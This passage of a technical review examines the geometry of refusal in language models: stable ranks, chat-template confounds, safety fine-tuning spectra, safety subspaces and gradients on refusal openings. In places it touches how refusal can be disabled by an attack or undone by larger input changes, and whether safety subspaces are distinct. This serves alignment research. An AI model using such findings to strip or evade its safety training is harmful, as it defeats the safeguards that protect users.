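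The same bound holds for an uncentred alignment shift matrix, with the average shift in place of the refusal direction.

The bound also gives a minimum spread for any measured stable rank. Labunets measured the stable rank of uncentred refusal residuals in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct on several sets of 60 harmful prompts and found values of about 1 to 3. A value of 3 means that the squared spread is at least twice the squared length of the refusal direction. A value close to 1 is ambiguous, because the harmful cloud could be thin, or round but small compared with its distance from the benign centre. Labunets correctly points out that having only 60 prompts cannot explain values this low, but this does not rule out the effect of the mean.

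Uncentred ranks can also fall during training because the mean grows. Suppose the spread stays at 50, divided equally among 50 directions, while the refusal direction lengthens from 5 to 10. The stable rank of the refusal residuals falls from 3 to 1.5, although the harmful cloud has kept its shape. Labunets compared the published OLMo checkpoints, saved after successive stages of training, and found longer refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Unless the spread grows in proportion, this lengthening alone should lower the uncentred stable rank.

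The uncentred matrix is still appropriate for measuring how much of the displacement between harmful prompts and the benign centre a single direction could account for, because that measurement has to include the gap. A stable rank of 1.5 then means that the best single direction accounts for two thirds of the squared displacement. It would be wrong to read the same 1.5 as the number of directions in which harmful prompts vary. When comparing the directions of two matrices rather than their stable ranks, Labunets treats the mean separately and centres the rest.

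### The chat-template confound

A chat model is trained on requests wrapped in a template, but its base model has no template. If the chat model receives the wrapped request and the base model receives the plain text, the difference between their activations reflects both the change in weights and the change in input.

Nakamura measures how much this matters in a single-author preprint of May 2026, using three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The prompts are harmful requests, ranging from cybercrime and weapons to harassment and fraud, with 200 benign factual questions as controls. The activations come from the residual stream at the last prompt token. For each pair of models, Nakamura builds four versions of the shift matrix.

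| Version | Later activation | Earlier activation | Further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Chat model, template | Base model, plain text | None |
| Template-matched | Chat model, template | Base model, template | None |
| Within the chat model | Chat model, template | Chat model, plain text | None |
| Difference-in-differences | Chat model, template | Base model, template | Subtract the average shift on control prompts |

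The naive shift is the template-matched shift plus the change the template causes in the base model. Fine-tuning cannot have caused the second part, because that part involves only the base model.

Matching the templates lowers the count. The 95% threshold ranks of the template-matched matrices, averaged over layers, are 12 for Llama, 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen. The naive matrices gave ranks 2.0 to 3.9 times as high. Nakamura concludes that the naive version overstates concentration, but a rank that is too high understates it.

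The template probably raises the rank because it changes which token is last. The wrapped prompt ends with the same token for every request, while the plain text ends with the request's last word or punctuation mark, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The naive difference therefore includes variation in how the requests end. The template and the mean distort the count in opposite directions here, but a study that ignored both could not assume that the errors cancel.

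Using the template on both models does not make the comparison perfectly fair, because one model learned the template during chat training, while for the base model it is unusual text. Some of the template-matched shift is therefore a learned response to formatting, which would appear on any request, harmful or not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to take such general shifts seriously. They fine-tuned models on narrow subjects and compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The differences were strongly biased towards the training subject. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. Chat training covers far more subjects, so its effect on unrelated text may be less distinctive.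 Still, a shift shared by harmful prompts may also occur on other prompts, and only control prompts can show whether it does.

Other comparisons of base and chat models meet the same difficulty. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, runs both kinds of model with and without the template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) matches the wording of the prompts, but gives the base version of Llama-3.1-8B plain text and keeps the template for the chat version. The parts of the network that it studies were largely present before chat training. Seven of the ten attention heads with the largest effects in early layers were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten in later layers. This does not bear on refusal directly, but it illustrates why describing the chat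 model alone cannot establish what training added.

### Subtracting the control shift

The difference-in-differences version removes the part of the shift that control prompts share. It takes the template-matched shift for each harmful prompt and subtracts the average template-matched shift over the control prompts. We can see what this does by averaging the result over the harmful prompts. With primes for the chat model,

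$$(\mu'_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - (\mu'_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) = r' - r$$

where $r'$ is the refusal direction in the chat model and $r$ is the same difference of means in the base model. The average row is the change in the refusal direction. If the base model did not separate harmful from benign prompts at all, $r$ would be zero and the average would be the chat model's refusal direction itself.

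Nakamura measured the cosine of the angle between the directions recovered from the shift matrices and the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Subtracting the control raised the cosines from between 0.18 and 0.39 to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.18 is much more than chance. The square of the cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. This share is 74% for Gemma, 59% for Llama and only 25% for Qwen, so Qwen's cosine of 0.50 is weaker agreement than it may sound. Perhaps Qwen's base model already separated harmful prompts from benign ones, which would make $r' - r$ differ from $r'$, but the cosine alone cannot distinguish this from other explanations. Nakamura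 concludes that the agreement with a single refusal direction holds well in two of the three families and should not be assumed in others.

The harmful prompts ask for help with something, while the controls are factual questions, so the subtraction may preserve a difference in form as well as in harm. The refusal direction has the same weakness if its harmful and benign prompts differ in other ways, so agreement between the two directions does not show that either reflects harm alone.

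The control subtraction affects the direction more than the count. It subtracts the same vector from every row, so it cannot change the singular values of the centred matrix. The same 76 to 80 components hold 95% of the centred total in both the template-matched and the difference-in-differences versions. Without centring, the subtraction can change the rank because it changes the length of the average row. Nakamura therefore uses the template-matched matrix to measure rank and the difference-in-differences matrix to find the direction.

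### How stable Nakamura's counts are

Nakamura repeated the count with fewer prompts in one middle layer each of Llama and Gemma. With 50, 100 and 200 prompts, the 95% threshold rank was 9, 16 and 17 in Llama and 12, 22 and 24 in Gemma. Doubling the prompts from 100 to 200 added only one or two components, and the final counts were about a tenth of the maximum that 200 prompts allow. This is good evidence that the uncentred counts are not simply a result of the sample size. The evidence is weaker for the centred counts of 76 to 80, which depend much more on small components and may well keep rising with more prompts.

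In a second check, Nakamura resampled the 200 prompts with replacement, 200 times per layer. The resampled counts usually varied by only one or two. However, in eight of the nine layers with reported figures, the original count was above the 95% range of the resampled counts. In Llama's layer 16, the original count was 17 and the range was 13 to 16. The largest gap was in Qwen's layer 24, where the original count was 49 and the range was 34 to 38. Nakamura notes that the resampled counts are biased downward, because resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, making the sample less varied and lowering its rank. The narrow ranges show that the count does not depend on a handful of unusual prompts, but they are not confidence intervals around the original values.

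The choice of threshold had by far the largest effect. When Nakamura lowered it from 95% to 80% of the total, the average count over a band of middle layers fell to 1 in Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 in Qwen. Nakamura describes the change as less than tenfold, but that does not fit Gemma, where the 95% counts in the three resampled middle layers were between 23 and 27.

This check also helps explain why the uncentred and centred counts differ. A threshold rank of 1 at 80% means that a single component holds at least 80% of the total, and Nakamura identifies that component with the average shift. If the average shift holds exactly 80%, the remaining components need to supply 15 of the other 20 points to reach 95%, which is 75% of the spread around the average. If it holds 90%, they need to supply 5 of the other 10 points, or 50% of the spread. After centring, the components must cover 95%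 of the spread. The uncentred count therefore applies a much more lenient threshold to the spread, especially when the average shift is large.

### Ranks for unrelated concepts

Even with a carefully measured rank of 12 in 4,096 dimensions, we need to know the rank of other concepts to tell whether safety training produced something unusual. Nakamura computed the same template-matched index in Llama and Gemma for two distinctions unrelated to safety, English versus French and questions versus statements.

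Nakamura reports the ranks of the unrelated concepts as fractions of the width. In components, they are about 32 to 35 in Llama, compared with 12 for the harmful requests, and about 31 to 37 in Gemma, compared with 17, so they are roughly two to three times as high. But a rank of 35 in 4,096 dimensions would also have looked very low if Nakamura had reported it alone for safety.

Language models seem to represent many concepts in few directions, so a low rank is not a sign of safety training. The harmful requests are only somewhat more concentrated than the comparison cases, and even this difference is hard to interpret. The ranks are uncentred, so the lower value for harmful requests could come from a larger average shift relative to the spread, even if the spread fills the same number of directions. Comparing centred ranks for the same concepts would help to settle this.

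The baseline covers only two concepts and two models, and other concepts might give lower values. It is still enough to show that a low value alone does not establish a special property of refusal. Nakamura relies on direction removal tests for any claim about refusal itself.

### What a report of an effective rank must state

A report should first state whether the matrix is the class covariance, the refusal residuals, the alignment shift matrix or a fitted map. It should also describe the rows, including the models, layer, token position, prompts and number of prompts. Averages over layers can hide large differences, such as Qwen's count of 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24. If the matrix compares a base model with a chat model, the report must say whether both received the template. Pan and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they fine-tuned a model that was already a chat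 model, so the same template suits both versions. For a fitted map, the report should also give the fitting method and say whether the map includes a constant.

The report must also describe the calculation, including the mean subtracted, if any, the measure used, the threshold, and whether the singular values were squared. If the matrix is uncentred, the report should also give the length of the mean row and the mean squared spread around it. Readers can use these two numbers to calculate the bound and see how much of a low rank the mean could explain. They can also tell whether a fall in rank during training came with a longer mean, a smaller spread or both.

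A single effective rank value also needs something to compare it with. Useful comparisons are the maximum possible with that number of prompts, the value with half as many prompts, the value on benign prompts, and the value for an unrelated concept.

A complete report of effective rank has to specify many measurement choices, as Nakamura's figure for Llama shows. Nakamura compares Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, using the chat template for both, and measures activations at the last prompt token for 200 harmful requests. The uncentred alignment shift matrix has a 95% threshold rank of 12, based on squared singular values and averaged over layers. Centring the matrix raises the rank more than sixfold.

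## How safety fine-tuning gives harmful inputs one dominant direction

Jain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the class covariance. They tracked it through safety fine-tuning in a small model trained on an invented language, which let them define exactly what makes a request harmful.

### An invented language with harmful requests

Jain and colleagues treat a request as an operator applied to an operand. In "design a bomb", the operator is "design" and the operand is "bomb". Neither is harmful alone, since "design a cycle" and a request for the history of bombs are both benign.

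In the invented language, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 text tokens. A probabilistic grammar generates the string by expanding a single symbol through random choices until only tokens remain. The operators are two task tokens. Each denotes a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself, and the correct answer applies both mappings to every text token. Pre-training used four grammars, and the same task token could denote a different mapping in each, so the model had to use the surrounding text to determine which mapping applied.

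Whether an input is harmful depends on the combination of operator and operand. Jain and colleagues split the symbols at the third of the grammar's six levels into two groups. Safety fine-tuning used ten task tokens. Two are unsafe with operands from either group, two are safe with either, and the other six are safe with one group and unsafe with the other. An input is harmful if both of its task tokens are unsafe for its operand. A model that used only the task tokens, or only the operand, would misclassify many inputs.

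The model has about 3 million parameters, six blocks and a residual stream with 192 coordinates. In each block, the first matrix of the MLP expands these to 768, a non-linear function acts on each one separately, and a second matrix reduces them to 192 again. Jain and colleagues trained the model on the grammars and mappings for 100,000 steps, then safety fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps using supervised safety fine-tuning, unlearning or DPO.

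For harmful inputs, the preferred answer was the null token at every position, which stands in for the near-identical refusals of real chat models. For benign inputs, the model had to keep applying the mappings, and it did so with at least 98.6% accuracy after each of the three methods. The model therefore still had to compute a specific answer for each benign input, while the answer was the same for every harmful one.

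### The two spectra during training

Jain and colleagues computed each class's covariance from the MLP activations at the last text token. They repeated this at successive checkpoints of DPO training with the larger of their two learning rates.

In the sixth and last block, the largest eigenvalue for harmful inputs changed more than any other and ended at about 62% of the total. The spectrum for benign inputs stayed much the same, and its largest eigenvalue ended at 12%. The fifth block and the other two training methods showed the same pattern.

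The benign spectrum is a control because both classes pass through the same weights. If training had narrowed the model's activations in general, the benign spectrum would have narrowed too.

However, the two percentages compare the two classes within the trained model, and Jain and colleagues do not give the harmful share before safety fine-tuning. Their evidence that training raised this share is a description of how the spectrum changed between checkpoints, which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

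### Did one direction grow, or did the others shrink?

Suppose, as an invented example, that before safety fine-tuning the harmful inputs had a variance of 12 along their leading direction and 88 in all the others together, the same shares as the benign inputs. The top share could then rise to 62% either because the 12 grew or because the 88 shrank.

| | Leading direction | All others | Total | Top share |
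|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 88 | 100 | 12% |
| Leading direction grows | 144 | 88 | 232 | 62% |
| Others shrink | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 62% |

If the other directions all shrink by the same factor, the last two rows have identical variance shares, so every measure of effective rank gives them the same value even though they describe very different models. If the leading direction grew, harmful requests still differ from one another in the same ways as before fine-tuning, and later layers could still recover the content of each request. If the other directions shrank, the model has lost most of those differences.

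In the main text, Jain and colleagues write that the top eigenvalue "scales", and their figure caption describes an increased spread in a single direction. In the appendix, however, they conclude that training makes the model "lower down the spread" of harmful features. Growth is the better reading because the main text and caption describe the plotted eigenvalues themselves, while the appendix sentence closes a discussion of rank, where "spread" probably means the number of directions.

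Jain and colleagues also found that safety fine-tuning raised the Fisher criterion, which divides the variability between two clusters by the variability within them. This limits how the harmful cluster could have grown. In the invented example, growth raises the total variance within the harmful cluster from 100 to 232. If the benign cluster's variance stayed at 100, the combined variance within the two clusters rose by 66%. The criterion could then rise only if the squared distance between the cluster means grew by more than 66%, so if the harmful cluster did stretch this much, the two clusters must also have moved apart.

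### How the weights change

To find the cause, Jain and colleagues looked at the first MLP matrix in the last two blocks. Let $W$ be this matrix before safety fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ the change that training makes to it. For a vector $a$ entering the MLP, the new output is the old output plus a correction:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \sum_i s_i\,(v_i^{\top} a)\,u_i$$

Here $s_i$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, each $v_i$ is an input direction, and each $u_i$ is an output direction. The correction is large when $a$ aligns with an input direction that has a large singular value, and it is always a combination of the output directions.

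The input directions determine which requests the change affects. Jain and colleagues scaled every $a$ to length one, so that longer vectors would not produce larger values, and computed $s_i v_i^{\top} a$ for the 15 leading directions. The values in the first few directions were large for harmful inputs and close to zero for benign ones. The neurons whose weight changes aligned most closely with the first input direction contributed most to the correction.

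Jain and colleagues measured the sine of the angle between each output direction $u_i$ of the correction and the column space of $W$, the set of all outputs that the old matrix could produce. They kept only the leading part of this space, using their 99% criterion. A sine of 1 means that the old matrix produced almost nothing in that direction. The sines were very large after safety fine-tuning.

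A large sine is weak evidence by itself that fine-tuning uses new directions, because a random direction would also tend to have one. The old matrix maps 192 coordinates to 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random direction would have at least three quarters of its squared length outside that span, which corresponds to a sine of about 0.87. Stronger evidence comes from a control model that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions without any null tokens. Its sines were clearly smaller, so fine-tuning does not always use new directions to the same extent.

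The abstract describes this as aligning unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights. The null space measured is that of the transpose $W^{\top}$, which contains the directions orthogonal to every output of $W$, and not the usual null space of $W$, which contains the inputs that $W$ maps to zero. Harmful inputs still produce their old output $Wa$, and the correction adds a component in a new direction.

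We can now see how such a change could produce the dominant eigenvalue. Suppose the correction has a single term, $s\,(v^{\top}a)\,u$, with $u$ perpendicular to every old output. Over the harmful inputs, it moves the mean along $u$ by $s$ times the average of $v^{\top}a$, and it adds a variance along $u$ of

$$s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v^{\top}a)$$

The cloud stretches only because some harmful inputs trigger the correction more strongly than others. If every harmful input had the same $v^{\top}a$, the cloud would move without changing shape. On this account, an input's position along the dominant direction reflects how strongly it triggers the correction. This is a simplification, because the measured activations come after the non-linear step and changes in earlier blocks also alter $a$.

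Jain and colleagues also varied the size of the change by setting the weights to $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5, where 0 gives the old model and 1 the trained one. In the last two blocks, the leading direction for harmful inputs became more dominant as $\alpha$ rose, while the rank for benign inputs hardly changed. The single-term model predicts this, since the added variance grows with $\alpha^2$. If the top share is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and the correction is uncorrelated with the old output, the share should be about 29% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 79% at $\alpha = 1.5$. This is stronger evidence than the checkpoints alone because it ties the shape of the harmful cloud to the weight change itself, not just to training progress.

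A change in one matrix might fade in later layers, so Jain and colleagues compared activations for the same class before and after safety fine-tuning. They measured the angle between each direction spanned by the new activations and the space spanned by the old ones. This angle grew with depth for harmful inputs, but showed no similar trend for benign inputs. The weight change also developed gradually. Between steps 100 and 10,000, its output directions moved further outside the original matrix's column space, and its response became more specific to harmful inputs.

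### Sensitivity to small changes

Finally, Jain and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in the input. They took the score that the model gives to its most likely next token and computed the length of that score's gradient with respect to the input, which is a local Lipschitz constant. Safety fine-tuning lowered this constant for harmful inputs, most with DPO and unlearning, and raised it for benign ones. Jain and colleagues attribute the decrease to the lack of variety in the preferred answers for harmful inputs.

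Sensitivity can fall even though the cloud of activations for harmful inputs has stretched, because the covariance compares different inputs, while the gradient describes a tiny neighbourhood of a single input. Activations for two harmful requests can lie far apart while the score barely changes around either of them. The gradient also includes the effect on the output, which is the null token for both requests.

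A low gradient also does not guarantee that the refusal is hard to undo, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. A larger change can move an input to a region where the model treats it as benign.

### What the Llama models confirm

Jain and colleagues repeated some of this work on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing each pre-trained model with its chat version. They wrote about 50 simple prompts by hand, each pairing an operator with an operand, and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

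| Finding | Synthetic model | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign activations form separate clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weight change adds output in new directions | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Old and new activation spaces differ more for harmful inputs | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| The weight change responds mainly to harmful inputs | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
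| One direction dominates the harmful covariance | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| The output becomes less sensitive for harmful inputs | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

In Llama-2, moving the weights in steps from the pre-trained model to the chat model also increased the separation between the clusters. As in the synthetic model, the angle between the activation spaces before and after fine-tuning grew with layer depth and was larger for harmful inputs.

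The Llama results are harder to attribute to safety training. Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction fine-tuning but no safety fine-tuning, so the comparison includes the effects of both. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this hinders their analysis of the weight change. It also means the Llama angles can't be compared with those of a model fine-tuned only to follow instructions, the control that made the synthetic angles informative.

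More importantly for effective rank, neither separate clusters nor new directions imply that harmful activations have low rank. The 62% figure therefore rests on the synthetic model, and the Llama experiments neither confirm nor contradict it. The conclusion that several of the paper's claims transfer to realistic models is fair, but the Llama experiments did not test whether harmful activations have low rank.

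### Do harmful prompts have a subspace of their own?

Several proposals for protecting a model's safety training assume that safety occupies a small subspace that one could identify and guard. *LoX* (2025) defines a safety subspace by the leading output directions of the weight change from alignment training. *LSSF* (2026) builds a projection from a safety-trained model's activations and uses it to extract a low-rank part of such a weight change. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients of safety training are low-rank. These claims are about weights and gradients, so they are not further evidence that activations on harmful inputs have a low-rank covariance.

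Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, using five open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned chat models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the leading directions of the earlier alignment update. In Llama-3.2 1B, keeping the leading quarter of these directions gave 21% accuracy on maths, against 16% for an equal number of alignment directions chosen at random. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.29 with the leading directions and 3.11 with the random ones. The leading directions made both kinds of training more effective, so they were not specific to safety.

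The activation experiment is closer to the present question. Ponkshe and colleagues took 5,000 benign prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 5,000 from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each prompt they recorded the hidden state at the last generated token. For each set they then kept the leading singular directions, as many as its threshold rank, and compared the resulting subspaces. If the columns of $Q_h$ and $Q_b$ are the $k_h$ harmful and $k_b$ benign directions, the overlap is

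$$\frac{\|Q_h^{\top} Q_b\|_F^2}{\min(k_h, k_b)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every harmful direction and every benign one. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_h, k_b)/d$.

The subspaces for harmful and benign prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, and sometimes overlapped less. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts do not activate a distinct region of the model's representations. The conclusion held when they repeated the test in one or two of the smaller Qwen models at every layer, at earlier tokens, and with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset instead of the maths problems.

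The comparison with random subspaces is weak evidence, because activations for almost any two sets of text will share some directions. The evidence is weaker still if the mean was not subtracted, and Ponkshe and colleagues do not mention subtracting it. Suppose the mean holds 90% of the total in each set, and the two means have a cosine of 0.95. At any threshold up to 90%, each subspace is essentially the direction of its own mean, and the overlap is $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, however the prompts vary around the means.

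Comparing the two harmful sets is more informative, since a shared mean should affect every pair of sets. If harm had a large subspace of its own, the harmful sets should have had more in common with each other. But they also differ in form. ToxiGen consists of toxic and non-toxic statements about groups of people, while BeaverTails pairs questions with answers. The experiment counts against a large, separate subspace for harmful prompts, but it could easily miss one small direction that both harmful sets share, because that direction could disappear in an average over many others.

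### Low rank without a separate subspace

These results are compatible with the synthetic study, where harmful inputs had a dominant direction and benign ones did not. Effective rank counts the directions that one cloud of representations fills, so it neither determines nor is determined by overlap, which compares the directions of two clouds.

In this example, the space has 200 coordinates, and the benign cloud has equal variance along the first 50 and none along the rest. The table gives four possible harmful clouds, each with equal variance along the coordinates listed. The overlap uses every direction with nonzero variance.

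| Harmful cloud varies along | Participation ratio | Overlap with benign |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordinates 1 to 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Coordinates 51 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

In the first row, the harmful cloud has an effective rank of 1 and lies completely inside the span of the benign cloud. Its overlap is as high as that of the round cloud in the third row because the formula divides by the smaller number of directions, so high overlap is compatible with any difference in rank. Ponkshe and colleagues needed the threshold ranks $k_h$ and $k_b$ to calculate the overlap, and comparing these ranks would have tested the rank claim in real models, but they report only the overlap.

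Jain and colleagues' rank result is thus compatible with the overlap result, but their result about new output directions is somewhat at odds with it. If the learned change moves harmful activations into directions that the old weights did not use but leaves benign activations where they were, the dominant harmful direction should lie outside the benign span, as in the second row.

Differences between the experiments could account for this. In the synthetic model, the inner layer of the MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, so it has room for new directions that the residual stream may lack. Ponkshe and colleagues used hidden states, which don't have this extra width. Width is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jain and colleagues report that the second MLP matrix, which writes to the residual stream, also changed mostly in directions that its old weights hardly used.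 The token positions also differ. The synthetic measurement is taken just before the answer begins, when the model is about to refuse or comply, while the last generated token comes after a whole reply.

The two claims also differ in scope. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can strongly affect refusal in a given model, but they dispute that there is a stable subspace that encodes only safety, survives further fine-tuning, and can be edited without affecting anything else. Jain and colleagues did not test whether their dominant direction has these properties.

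A direct test would measure how much benign activations vary along the leading eigenvector $v$ of the harmful covariance, $v^{\top} C_{\text{benign}}\, v$, as a share of the total benign variance. In the published figures for the synthetic model, no direction holds more than 12% of the benign variance, so this share is at most 12%, even though $v$ holds 62% of the harmful variance. A share near 12% would mean that harmful inputs vary mainly along a direction that is also among the most important for benign ones, while a share near zero would mean that almost only harmful inputs vary along it.

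## How repeated refusal openings concentrate the change

In the synthetic study, every refusal was the same null token. Refusals in real training data vary more, but many begin with the same word, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". In an August 2026 preprint on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, Labunets argues that this repetition is one reason refusal takes up so few directions. Labunets starts from the training loss on the first token of the refusal and works backwards through the layers.

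### The gradient on the first refusal token

To choose the next token, the model compares the last layer's activation $h$ with a fixed vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, the token's output embedding. Each token gets a score $o_k = w_k^{\top}h + b_k$, where $b_k$ is a constant, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

If the refusal in the training data starts with token $r$, the loss on that token is

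$$-\log p_r = -o_r + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The gradient with respect to $h$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise this loss fastest. The first term contributes $-w_r$. The second contributes every token's embedding, weighted by the token's probability. Together they give

$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is the model's average output embedding minus the target token's embedding. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction, towards the target's embedding and away from the average.

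In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", with perpendicular embeddings of length one, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the target is "I", the gradient is $(-0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.3)$, and a step against it raises the score of "I" and lowers the other two. If the target is "Sure", the gradient is $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.7)$.

If every refusal starts with the same token, the gradients for all prompts share the term $-w_r$. The average embedding varies with each prompt's probabilities, but the gradients are still close to parallel unless the average embeddings differ a lot or cancel the shared term.

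### How the commonest opening limits the stable rank

For $N$ training examples, we can stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix. Let $P$ hold the predicted probabilities, one row per example, and let $E$ be the target matrix, in which each row has a 1 in the column of that example's first refusal token and zeros elsewhere. With the embeddings as the columns of $W$, the gradient matrix is

$$G = (P - E)\,W^{\top}$$

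Labunets proves a lemma about the stable rank of $E$. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that start with token $k$. Two different columns of $E$ never have a 1 in the same row, so they are perpendicular, and the singular values of $E$ are the lengths of its columns, $\sqrt{c_k}$. Their squares add up to $N$, and the largest square is the count of the commonest token. Therefore

$$\text{stable rank of } E = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{frequency of the commonest first token}}$$

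The stable rank is $80/60 = 1.33$ if 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", and $80/5 = 16$ if 16 different openings occur five times each.

We can also use the lemma to compute the other measures, because the shares $p_i$ in them are the frequencies of the first tokens. The entropy rank, for example, is sensitive to rare openings that don't affect the stable rank.

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Stable rank | Entropy rank |
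|---|---|---|
| "I" 80 times | 1 | 1 |
| "I" 60 times, "Sorry" 20 times | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| "I" 60 times, 20 others once each | 1.33 | 3.7 |
| 16 openings, five times each | 16 | 16 |

Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset barely changes the stable rank, which depends mainly on how often the most common opening occurs.

The gradient matrix also contains $P$, which can offset most of the variety in $E$. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to starting its answer with "I", and we train it on $m$ other openings in equal numbers. Every row of $P - E$ then has a 1 in the column for "I" and a $-1$ in the column for its target. The stable rank of this matrix is $2m/(m+1)$. With 16 openings, that is 1.9, compared with 16 for the targets alone. It stays below 2 however many openings we use, because every example pushes the model away from "I".

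The limit disappears once the model has learned the new openings. If it gives each of the 16 openings a probability of 1/16, the stable rank of $P - E$ is 15. So the effect of varied openings on the gradients should depend on the stage of training, and a model that already refuses in one fixed way will show a smaller effect.

Labunets tested the effect of the targets on such a model, using 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and safe responses. The model refused all 80 with an answer starting with "I". Labunets replaced these answers with short refusals drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token, and computed the gradients. The model and prompts stayed the same, so only the targets could alter the gradients. The gradients' stable rank rose with the number of phrases, but at the last layer it soon levelled off, which Labunets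 attributes to the constant $P$.

### From the last layer to earlier ones

The formula for $g$ applies only to the last layer, while the refusal directions that work best in this model come from layers 7 to 10. Backpropagation computes the gradients for earlier layers by working down from the last layer, one layer at a time. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the upper layer's activation responds to small changes in the lower layer's activation.

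Suppose for the moment that all prompts have the same Jacobian $B$ between two layers, and that it is invertible. Its condition number $\kappa$ is the most that it stretches any direction divided by the least. Labunets shows that for any gradient matrix $A$,

$$\frac{\text{stable rank of } A}{\kappa^2} \;\le\; \text{stable rank of } AB \;\le\; \kappa^2 \times \text{stable rank of } A$$

In the worst case, $B$ stretches the total as much as possible and the leading direction as little as possible, which changes the ratio of their squared lengths by a factor of $\kappa^2$. A map that stretches all directions about equally therefore roughly preserves the stable rank, so variety at the last layer carries over to the layers further down.

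The factors multiply across layers, so the bound quickly becomes useless. There are eight steps from layer 15, the last in this model, to layer 7. If the condition number is only 1.3 at each step, the bound allows the stable rank to change by a factor of 67 in either direction. If the condition number is 2, the factor is 65,536, although the stable rank of 80 gradients cannot exceed 80.

The assumption of a common Jacobian is also false. Attention weights depend on the prompt, so each prompt has its own Jacobian. For these reasons, Labunets presents the theorem as an idealised case and then turns to measurement.

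Over the nine pool sizes, the gradients' stable rank at layer 7 averaged 2.27 times that at layer 15, with a standard deviation of 0.18 and a range from 1.93 to 2.47. The steadiness of this ratio matters more than its size because, if the ratio hardly changes with the openings, anything that raises the stable rank at the last layer raises it at layer 7 in about the same proportion. The stable-rank ratio between the layer-7 gradients and the target matrix varied much more, from 0.50 to 1.94, as we would expect if $P$ suppresses more of the variety when there is more to suppress.

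Labunets also used the largest pool to fit a single linear map from the layer-15 gradients to the layer-7 gradients. The map used the 20 leading directions at layer 15, which accounted for 99.8% of the squared length there. Its squared error was 35% of the squared length at layer 7, and its implied ratio of stable ranks was off by about a third. A single map therefore describes much of the relationship between the two layers' gradients, but Labunets fitted and tested it on the same 80 examples, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

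These figures are for gradients with respect to activations, and training does not change activations directly. It changes the weights, and the activations change as a result. To first order, a small step on one example changes its activation by

$$-\eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ describes how the activation responds to each weight. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ can shrink some directions of $g$ and stretch others. Labunets measured the real changes by taking one small step on the weights for a single prompt, recording how the activation on that prompt moved, and restoring the weights before the next prompt.

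The measured activation changes did not show the same growth. On nine sets of prompts, the gradients' stable rank again increased from layer 15 to layer 7, by a factor of 2.16 on average, while that of the measured changes fell slightly, to 0.83 times its layer 15 value (standard deviation 0.13). The doubling therefore applies to the gradients and should not be used to predict activation changes. The results better support the weaker claim that the variety in the activation changes is mostly preserved between the two layers.

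### Do the updates match the refusal residuals?

If refusal training produced the refusal direction through many such steps, the steps should resemble the refusal residuals. Labunets compared the two on seven sets of 60 prompts. For each prompt, the target was the model's own refusal, the answer it gave after an attack had disabled refusal, or random English tokens. Labunets reversed the sign of each measured change to align it with the gradient, so a match should appear as opposite mean directions.

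The mean update pointed against the refusal direction when the targets were refusals, and along that direction when either of the other targets was used. The effect was clear at layer 7 but only partial at layer 15.

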